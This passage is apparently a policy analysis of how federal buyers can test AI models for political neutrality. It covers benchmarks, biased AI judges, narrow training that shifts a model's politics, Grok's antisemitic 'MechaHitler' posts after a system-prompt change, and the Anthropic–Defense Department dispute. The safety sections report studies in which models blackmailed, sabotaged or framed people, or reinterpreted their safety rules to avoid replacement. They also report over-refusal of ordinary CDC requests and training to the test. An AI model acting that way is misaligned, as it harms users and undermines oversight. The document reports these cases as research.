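| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Llama 4 clearly did worst, but the top four scores are too close to rank reliably. If every pair is an independent trial, a score of 95% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,350), or about 1.2 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider because many pairs share a topic.

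The comparison was also uneven. Claude had its consumer system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the result, so ChatGPT users may have seen better answers than GPT-5's score suggests. An agency that plans to write its own system prompt needs to know how a model scores without one.

Anthropic gives that figure in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%. Scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart.

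Neutrality scores are also hard to compare over time. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it made a small change to how the grading software handled answers in unusual formats, and the scores of earlier models shifted slightly.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes another approach. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, another OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

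- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a valid reason

The worst score for an older model was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers did not score zero, so they would fail a contract that required a zero on this test.

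OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure covers responses on every topic, and few users ask about politics, so it doesn't measure how often the model slants a political answer.

In both cases the developer defined neutrality, wrote the questions and used its own model as the main judge. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which lets outsiders check the results but also lets developers train for the test. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers generated 3,240 new pairs from the test's categories to try to make a model more even-handed. A vendor could do the same just to raise its score.

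### How refusals and the judge change the score

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 pairs on subjects like voter ID and gun laws. In each pair, one prompt asks for an essay supporting the left's position and the other for an essay supporting the right's. A perfectly fair judge would find:

- 70 pairs with two equally good essays
- 10 pairs in which the left's essay is better
- 4 pairs in which the right's essay is better
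- 10 pairs in which the model refuses both requests
- 6 pairs in which it refuses only the right's request

The score depends on how the tester treats the 16 pairs that contain a refusal. If every refusal counts as a failure, the model scores 70%. If the tester leaves those pairs out, it scores 70 out of 84, or 83%. If refusing both sides counts as neutral and refusing one side does not, it scores 80%. If all refusals count as neutral, it scores 86%.

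The 86% rule is the hardest to defend because it does not penalize a model for helping one side and refusing the other, which is about as clear a bias as a test can detect. The 80% rule is more reasonable, but a model that refused every political request would score 100% under it. The 70% rule penalizes refusals that most people would want, such as declining to write a misleading voting flyer for either party.

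Now suppose the tester uses the 80% rule with a politically biased AI judge. One judge favors the left's essays. It rates the left's essay as better in 7 of the 70 equal pairs and misses 2 of the 4 pairs in which the right's essay was better. Another judge favors the right's essays. It rates the right's essay as better in 7 of the equal pairs and misses 5 of the 10 pairs in which the left's was better.

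| Judge | Even-handed | Favors the left | Favors the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Overrates the left's essays | 75 | 23 | 2 |
| Overrates the right's essays | 78 | 11 | 11 |

The main score moves by only a few points, but the last judge makes a left-leaning model look perfectly balanced. A buyer who sees only the main score would miss this, so vendors should report which side each failure favored.

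Both problems occur in practice. In Anthropic's April 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview had an even-handedness score of 94.5% and a refusal rate of 13.5%. If those are simple shares of pairs and of answers, the failed pairs contain only 5.5% of the answers, so some pairs with a refusal must have passed. Anthropic found similar refusal rates across ideological perspectives, so the refusals probably did not favor one party, but they still left users without the help they asked for.

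AI judges also disagree. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers and sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex. Claude failed those pairs. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise.

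These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Judges can also agree because they share a bias.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, but all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral overall. This suggests that buyers should trust models' rankings of neutrality more than their absolute scores.

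A judge model that leans in one direction is a more serious problem. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content and 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A judge that made those errors could report left-wing bias in a balanced answer and miss right-wing bias in another.

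### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

Another way to avoid the problem of AI judges is to ask people. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models side by side and judged their slant, making 180,126 assessments across 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

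The study's most persuasive finding is that Democrats and Republicans both perceived the lean, which makes it hard to dismiss as a Republican grievance. A short instruction to be neutral, which a vendor could add to a system prompt in minutes, reduced the perceived lean, particularly among Republicans.

Perceived slant still depends on the reader as well as the model. If most readers believe something false, an accurate answer will look biased to them. The researchers avoided much of this problem by asking mainly about trade-offs between values, but their results are therefore little evidence of slant on factual questions. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the same researchers, says the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship in the process.

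### Whether everyone gets the same facts

The truth-seeking principle requires a different test. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 politically relevant topics. They repeated each request 100 times, each time describing a different fictional American, with details such as age, education and occupation. Software then converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and scored their similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. The models' scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, with Grok 4 scoring highest.

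Models vary their answers even for the same user, so Banyas and colleagues also asked each question 100 times for the same person. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the user's identity better than either score alone.

The passing mark is the average score, 0.86, so some models will fail however good they all become. The test also does not check whether the facts are true. A model that gave everyone the same five falsehoods would score very well, as would one that gave everyone five true facts that all helped one party. Some variation is also useful, since a farmer and a nurse who ask about a new health law may need different facts.

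### Is political neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral. Moderate opinions aren't neutral, because they are political positions too. Refusing to take a position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even stating a fact can imply a view. In their example, a model asked how much of the budget should go to schools states the current share, which a reader may take as an endorsement.

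The same is true of framing and emphasis. An answer about voter ID can begin with election security or with access to voting, but it has to put one of them first. The midpoint also depends on whom the tester includes. The center of the Swiss parliament differs from the center of the US Congress, and if one party moves, the midpoint moves too, even though no argument has become better or worse.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and argued that nobody could achieve all three at once. He thought neutral effects were impossible because any institution changes which beliefs flourish. Trump's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments requires neutral aims. The tests measure outputs, which are evidence of a developer's aims but can't prove them.

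Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and define eight approximations of it that developers can build and test. One, "uniform neutrality", requires a model to give about the same answer to a question whatever information it has about the user. ConsistencyAI is roughly a test of this. Another, "reasonable pluralism", means presenting all the reasonable views. A third, "system transparency", means telling users about a system's biases, and it resembles the disclosure that Vought accepts from vendors.

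A test can help with most purchasing decisions even if perfect neutrality can't be achieved. An agency choosing between two chatbots only needs to know which one treats its users more fairly.

The ways to approximate neutrality conflict, so somebody still has to choose among them. Refusing to answer is fair and safe but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view is helpful, but the answers get long and someone must decide which views are reasonable. The argument that true neutrality is impossible is still a good reason to keep absolute promises of it out of contracts, though a vendor can promise to run a defined test and share the results.

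### When balance and accuracy conflict

The order's two principles conflict when the evidence favors one party's claim. Suppose one user asks a model what research supports the claim that humans are causing most of the current global warming, and another asks what research supports the claim that the warming is mostly natural. Democratic politicians are more likely to make the first claim, and the evidence for it is far stronger. A truthful model will answer the first user fully and tell the second that the research mostly contradicts the claim.

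A judge looking for equal depth and equal strength of evidence could mark that pair as biased. The model could pass by inventing support for the weaker claim or by describing the stronger one as more doubtful than it is, but either would violate the truth-seeking principle. Fisher and colleagues call this risk "both-sidesism", which means treating a less credible view as equally valid.

Balance can also conflict with accuracy when the evidence is against a position more common on the left. Rent control is more popular among Democrats, but most economic studies find that it reduces the supply of rental housing. A model that gave equal weight to the claim that it doesn't would be balanced but misleading.

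Both companies try to allow for this. Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay accurate on every topic. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". These limits are sensible, but the judge then has to decide when a consensus exists and which viewpoints are legitimate, and the parties often disagree about both.

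A tester can reduce the problem by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Whether humans cause warming belongs in an accuracy test, with answers checked against the research. Whether to tax carbon belongs in a paired-prompt test, because the answer depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm. Requests for persuasive essays also belong there, since the user has asked for one side. Mixed questions, such as whether a carbon tax would be worth its cost, need both kinds of grading. People will still disagree about how to classify some questions, but they can debate that publicly before the test.

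### What a test result can tell a contracting officer

A contracting officer buying a benefits chatbot could run a few hundred paired prompts about benefits on each finalist, using the system prompt and filters that the public would encounter. The results would be good evidence of which product treats opposing views more equally on the agency's own subject, and would show whether a product helps one side and refuses the other. General scores like Anthropic's can't replace this test because they average across 150 topics, most of them unrelated to benefits.

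Small tests can detect only large differences. With 100 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the officer could not confidently say that a product scoring 85% was better. Anthropic's test also covers only one short prompt and one answer at a time, mainly on US politics, so it doesn't show how a model behaves after an hour of conversation or in Spanish. Barmettler found that models gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 50% to 98% of referendums, depending on the model.

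After the purchase, the officer needs to know whether an update has changed the model's politics. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical method for this. A tester asks the same questions many times before and after a possible change, and software measures how similar the two sets of answers are on average. The software then repeatedly shuffles answers between the sets to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the software raises an alarm. The researchers secretly gave models religious or political instructions in some trials and left the instructions unchanged in others, and the method was right in 95% to 100% of cases.

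The method needs no access to the model's code or system prompt, so an agency could use it even if a reseller could not get documents from the developer. But it can't show whether the model was neutral to begin with, and a harmless change in writing style might also trigger a false alarm. An agency that ran it weekly with a 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year.

Trump's order bans intentional bias, but none of these tests can prove what a developer intended, so a lopsided result may not be enough to show a breach. The Energy Department's clause doesn't depend on intent, so the same result could support a finding of breach under that clause.

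## Does the neutrality requirement conflict with safety training?

As written, the two Unbiased AI Principles allow developers to train models to refuse requests that could cause serious harm. But they conflict with training that makes a model avoid contested questions, especially about race and sex. Training a model to be neutral could also accidentally change its behavior on other subjects. Several experiments show that narrow training can have this effect, but none of them tested a model that a developer had tuned to comply with Trump's order.

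### Which refusals the principles affect

The table lists five prompts, how safety training usually handles each one, and what the two principles require. The second column describes common practice, which varies by developer.

| Prompt | Usual result of safety training | What the principles require | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a pathogen spread more easily | Refusal | No false statements in the reply | No |
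| A joke full of racial slurs | Refusal | Probably equal treatment of every group | Only if the model refuses for some groups |
| Whether men and women differ by nature in their interests | A cautious answer, sometimes a vague one | A truthful answer that admits uncertainty | Yes, if the model dodges the question |
| An essay for one party's tax plan | The essay | Nothing against it, since the user asked | Only if the model refuses one party |
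| Whether a vaccine is safe | An answer based on medical research | A truthful answer that includes known risks | Rarely |

A model can openly refuse to help with a pathogen without violating the truth-seeking principle. The principle applies because the request is for factual information, but the order requires models to be "truthful in responding", and an open refusal contains no false statement. Stopping someone from making a biological weapon isn't a partisan judgment either. The principle would rule out a safeguard in which the model pretends to help but gives instructions that won't work, because that is lying, even if the reason is good.

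Some refusals of this kind go too far. For example, a model might refuse to answer a government virologist's ordinary question about how a disease spreads. She would have good reason to complain, but about the model's usefulness rather than its politics.

The slur-filled joke is harder to classify because the objection to it rests partly on values. People disagree about how much offense matters, so an official could call the refusal ideological. The joke isn't a request for facts, so the official would have to rely on the neutrality principle, and the best argument would be that the model treats groups unequally. Of the three incidents in the order, only the one about images of white people's achievements involved a refusal. In the Federal Register text, Trump complained that the model refused while "complying with the same request for people of other races". A model therefore has a good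 defense if it refuses slurs against every group, but not if it writes the joke about white people and refuses the same joke about Black people. A developer can check for this by swapping the groups in the prompt.

The order conflicts with cautious training most directly on questions about sex differences. Trump's definition of DEI includes the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex." Suppose an analyst at the Labor Department asks whether men and women differ on average in the kinds of work that interest them, and why. Surveys find average differences, and researchers disagree about how much is due to biology and how much to upbringing. A truthful answer gives both facts, rather than withholding them by changing the subject or hiding the uncertainty by presenting the biological explanation as settled.

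The wording leaves doubt about whether one part of that answer is allowed. Some researchers think biased hiring helps explain who does which job, so a full account would mention it. But Trump's list of DEI concepts includes unconscious bias, and a strict official could object if the answer mentions it. The truth-seeking principle supports including the explanation and saying how strong the evidence for it is.

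Critics on the other side of politics also dislike evasive answers. Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several public chatbots about social identity and found that the models sometimes refused, avoided hard trade-offs or fell back on "generic 'fairness talk'". Versions of Claude 3 at first resisted considering identity and emphasized treating each person as a unique individual. The researchers think this can do harm, for example when a model helps to assess a child for autism or ADHD. Gender affects how a child shows distress and how readily adults refer the child for a diagnosis, so a model that ignores it may miss the condition. But the researchers' remedy differs from Trump's, because they also want models to point out structural disadvantage, which he would presumably call DEI.

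Writing a partisan essay at a user's request should not violate the order, which exempts judgments that the user prompts. If the user wants the essay to include invented crime statistics, the model has a nonpartisan reason to refuse.

Developers want their models to be accurate about vaccine safety, and the order requires it. The two could conflict if a developer trained its model to leave out a known side effect, such as the rare cases of heart inflammation after some Covid-19 vaccines, to avoid discouraging vaccination. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to mention the risk and how small it is. An official who distrusts the research might want the model to call the whole question open, but the order requires models to prioritize scientific inquiry, not an agency's opinion.

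Trump's three examples all concern offense or the representation of different groups, and none involves weapons, crime or self-harm. A developer that loosened its safety training in general in response to the order would go much further than the text requires. It could instead change how the model handles questions about race and sex without changing its refusal on pathogens, if the two can be separated in practice.

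### What the guidance says about safety filters

Vought lets agencies ask what safety filters block, but he does not ban the filters. He seems to assume that safeguards will stay, because he suggests that agencies ask about controls for adding their own instructions to the developer's system prompts or content filters. A benefits agency could use such a control to make a chatbot stricter, for example by stopping it from giving medical advice.

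Critics worry more about the pressure on companies than about the requirement's wording. In an August letter to GSA, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other groups warned that undefined standards of ideological neutrality "could undermine the accuracy, reliability, and safety" of models the government buys. This could happen if a company, unsure which filters an official will dislike, removes the doubtful ones in advance. EPIC's summary of the letter includes no example of a model that has become less safe this way, so the risk is plausible but undocumented.

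### When narrow training spreads

A developer who tries to change only a model's political answers might change other behavior too. The best-known example of this is "emergent misalignment", which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They trained models on code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code. Other researchers have since found the effect in several families of models and with other harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

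Neutrality training would not use harmful examples, but *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found that respectable material can have the same effect. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were in dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then trained separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and culture. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of every answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

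| What the model learned from | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics answers | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning economics answers | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

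The workplace-advice row is probably the most relevant to government buyers. An agency or reseller could easily train a model on a few dozen polished answers about hiring and performance reviews, and would not expect this to change the model's views on the environment. This result gives agencies a good reason to ask resellers whether they have done any further training, as Vought's optional list allows.

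The training also weakened the models' restraint. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views and 85 for hard-left views, and scored how extreme the answers were. The original model scored 0.09 on the first set and 0.11 on the second. After the right-leaning economics training, it scored 0.28 and 0.31. Because both scores rose, the training seems to have made the model less cautious in general as well as moving it to the right. In separate examples, a model trained on right-leaning economics repeated race-science claims about IQ, and one trained on left-leaning economics defended revolutionary violence. Even a model trained on 100 answers expressing musical tastes coded as conservative, such as a preference for country music, scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts.

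A vendor or buyer who checked only general ability could miss all of this, because the political models scored within one percentage point of the original model on a standard math test.

The balanced economics answers matter most for the neutrality requirement, because a developer trying to comply would probably use something like them. Models trained on them ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that "balanced" economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the model's starting point. But GPT-4.1 may have started left of center, in which case the balanced data moved it toward the middle. Either way, the developer couldn't assume that balanced data produces a balanced model and would have to measure the result on many subjects.

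The effect would probably be smaller in a commercial model. The researchers trained a finished model on a tiny set of examples, whereas a developer would mix political examples into far more training data, including refusals of dangerous requests. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning model kept a clear shift in only two of ten categories. The shifts in Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an outside set of survey questions, right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1's partisan score only from 0.05 to 0.01.

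Graham and colleagues also tried putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt instead of retraining it. The prompt produced most of the same shift on economics but usually much less on other subjects, where right-leaning economics examples produced hardly any. A vendor that wants to change only a model's political answers may therefore do less damage with a system prompt than with new training, although a badly written prompt can still do a lot of damage.

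The reasons a developer gives during training can matter as much as the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other's to a love of American things. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

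In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared bare rules with the same rules plus explanations of the values behind them. The models could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and some reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing so. One model did this 20% of the time with bare rules and 2% with explanations. Neutrality rules might work similarly. A developer that trains a model never to take sides, without explaining why, could get a model that won't contradict a user who thinks bleach cures infections. A developer that explains that users should make up their own minds about values, based on accurate facts, has a better chance of avoiding this, though nobody in these studies tested either approach.

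### When training for truth produces a political lean

An older result suggests that the order's two principles could work against each other in training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during training to teach the main model to produce high-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements about science, everyday facts and similar subjects, after removing the little political content they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same political topic.

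In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left. The models clearly preferred left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labor unions, but preferred right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues checked whether style explained the result, for instance if false statements and right-leaning ones both used more negations. Style seemed to explain the lean for only one of the four datasets, and they could not identify the cause of the rest.

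The finding is now mainly of historical interest. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, another language model had written the political statements, and the researchers did not test finished assistants. The finding also doesn't show that the truth is left-wing, since most of the statements express opinions. Training on Graham and colleagues' balanced data moved a much stronger model to the right, so the direction of the lean appears to depend on the training data. But a developer who trains only for accuracy could still produce a model with a political lean. Trump's ban on intentional bias wouldn't cover that lean, but the Energy Department's clause would.

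### How the principles could make models safer

Safety researchers also want models to be truthful and to admit uncertainty, and there is some evidence that training for these traits helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its models. In fictional tests, a model acting as a company's agent could blackmail an employee, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goals. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases.

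The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. That lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The best version of the instruction told the AI to acknowledge its uncertainty openly, act transparently and oppose deception. The resulting examples contained more explicit moral reasoning, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The instruction also told the AI to follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so honesty and openness about uncertainty may not explain the whole drop. But a developer that took the truth-seeking principle seriously would be training traits close to those two.

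In the experiment, training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate safety audits. A vendor that trained on paired political prompts could likewise raise its model's neutrality score without making the model less slanted in ordinary work. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with material that looked nothing like the test. About 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of conversations in which the AI advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modeled on the test. In another experiment, a set of documents about Anthropic's principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

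Truthfulness can also protect users directly. Graham and colleagues trained models on food-safety advice, then tested them on prompts from users with dangerous delusions. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 for pushing back on the delusions. A model trained on false advice scored 0.10, and it agreed with a user with diabetes who blamed blocked chakras and stopped taking insulin. A third model was trained only on accurate advice, but written in the soothing tone of a wellness magazine, and it scored 0.58. A federal health agency could object to such flattery under the truth-seeking principle, but the Energy Department's ban on disfavoring any "viewpoint" could make that objection harder.

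Disclosure could also give buyers an early sign that a product has become less reliable. Vought's memo lets agencies ask for tests of a model's honesty and accuracy, including its scores on ambiguous questions, where a model is more likely to guess. Vendors also have contract duties to report weakened guardrails. The benefit depends on vendors being candid, since, as Hickok points out, the memo allows them to evaluate themselves.

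### Grok and the "politically incorrect" instruction

Attempts to correct a model's politics can go badly wrong, as one did with xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Musk had been unhappy with some of Grok's answers, including its statement that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR notes that the statement was true, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes.

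Around the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well supported, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that these instructions were public because xAI had begun publishing the prompt after an earlier scandal. In May, Grok had repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the prompt. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots.

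On July 8, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on X. It accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, pointed out the Jewish surname on an account it had linked to her, and explained the remark with antisemitic stereotypes. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the "problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler. Other users got it to write violent rape stories. NPR reports that xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same day, and that Grok had apparently stopped posting text by the afternoon.

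xAI apologized and gave a somewhat different explanation. Its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, blamed an update to code that ran before the language model and was "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, old code had made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. Willison (2025) quotes a further passage in which xAI identified three instructions as the cause after testing them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. None of the three is the published line that NPR quoted, although The Decoder also describes the cause as an outdated instruction in the system prompt.

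The difference matters for a policy that relies on disclosure. If xAI's account is right, an agency that had read the published prompt would have missed the lines that caused the behavior. The published line might have looked like an attempt at truth-seeking, since it called for well-substantiated claims. An agency that ran the same model without X's code and prompt might never have seen the behavior.

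The episode is evidence that a crude instruction against political correctness can override a model's safety training within hours, but it is weaker evidence against the neutrality requirement. Trump's order doesn't tell developers to make models offensive, and Grok's answers about Jews were false and bigoted, so they would have failed the truth-seeking principle. A short instruction to be neutral, like the one in Polarization Research Lab's study, is also very different from an instruction not to fear giving offense. But a developer rushing to remove perceived left-wing bias could confuse the two.

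On July 14, six days after the posts, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The announcement did not mention the incident. Trump signed the order nine days later, so its principles did not apply to the awards.

### The campaign to bar Grok under the order

In August, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) and more than 30 other organizations asked Vought to block Grok from all federal work. They argued that the July posts, the "white genocide" claims, doubts about the Holocaust death toll and climate-denial talking points violated both principles. They also complained that xAI had published no safety testing. Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups opposed many of Trump's policies, and Public Citizen thought the government should not trust any LLM until Congress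 had passed stronger rules. The group's motives don't weaken its argument about Grok, which is based on the order's own principles.

When Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, faced questions in the Senate in September, Senator Jacky Rosen described antisemitic answers from Grok. Kratsios replied that her examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and were the type of behavior the order was meant to prevent. Later that month, GSA made Grok available to every agency. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) called Kratsios's answers an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violated the order. That slightly overstates what he said. He condemned the examples but never said that Grok itself was ineligible. When Senator Ed Markey pressed him, he answered only that a model would violate the order "if" it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate.

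Whether Grok violated the order is debatable. xAI wrote the July instructions deliberately, but it published at least some of them, and the order lets developers build in judgments that users can readily see. The company also removed the offending lines within days, and vendors get a reasonable period to correct problems. The truth-seeking complaint is stronger, because disclosure doesn't excuse false answers. OMB could have settled the matter by evaluating the version agencies would use and publishing the result, as the groups requested in October.

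In a third letter in February 2026, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), the groups wrote that OMB had still not told agencies to stop using Grok. They added a complaint about the sexual images of children, and of women without their consent, that Grok had begun producing in December. Neither of Trump's principles covers such images, since an abusive image need not be partisan or make a factual claim. For this complaint, the groups relied on OMB's April 2025 memo on using AI, which requires agencies to drop a system if they can't adequately reduce its risks.

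GSA's own staff had found a similar problem. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes an internal report that found in Grok "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too willing to do what users asked when nobody had added extra safeguards. The newspaper's sources said GSA had kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try out different models, largely because of safety concerns. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, said the agency had evaluated Grok rigorously and followed its established procedures.

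The order does not address excessive compliance, the opposite of the fault in Trump's example of a refusal. A model that gave accurate instructions for spreading a pathogen to anyone who asked, whatever their politics, would satisfy both of the order's principles. An agency that wants a model to refuse such requests must rely on other rules or its own contract terms.

The Wall Street Journal also reported that the Defense Department's chief of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, had stepped down partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. Officials did find Grok's lack of restraint useful in war games, where the model was good at imitating an adversary. A spokesman said the department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil.

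In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks of using Grok on classified systems (Warren, 2026). She asked about leaks, cyberattacks and mistaken targeting decisions, and whether anyone had tested the model in the usual way. She mentioned Grok's antisemitic posts but did not cite the neutrality order.

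## Do the requirements conflict with developers' limits on use?

Trump's order and Vought's memo leave developers free to restrict what customers do with their models. The conflict comes from a separate demand for contract terms allowing "any lawful use", which Hegseth and GSA combined with neutrality language in early 2026. That demand led to a bitter dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic. Trump called the company "woke", although the dispute was about contract terms, not Claude's answers.

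### Answers, refusals and permissions

People use "woke AI" to complain that a model gives slanted answers, that it refuses too much, or that its developer limits what customers may do. Different rules apply to each complaint.

| | Example | What controls it | Trump's order | "Any lawful use" terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | A summary of the evidence on voter ID laws | Training and system prompt | Must be truthful and neutral | No effect |
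| **Refusal** | Declining to explain how a virus spreads | Training, system prompt and filters | Allowed, unless the refusal is itself slanted | Depends on the wording |
| **Permission** | A contract term against mass surveillance | Usage policy or contract | Not covered | Remove the limit |

The order bans ideological judgments in "an LLM's outputs". Refusals are outputs, so the order can apply to a model that refuses a request about one race and grants it for another. It doesn't apply to contract terms, which aren't outputs, even if the developer's reasons for them are political. Vought requires agencies to collect the acceptable use policy but doesn't tell vendors to change it. If an agency can't accept a limit, it can buy another product.

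The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three separate controls on the commercial version of Claude: trained behavior, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a much weaker safeguard, which records risk scores that Anthropic can't see and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts either, so it relies on the customer to follow the usage policy.

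In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in the dispute over usage limits. It was weak evidence for them, because the refusals came from a model set up for the general public, and the judge found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution.

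### How "any lawful use" joined the neutrality language

The military's demand began separately from the neutrality policy. In fall 2025, before Vought issued his memo, the Department of Defense was discussing deploying Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a contract provision allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

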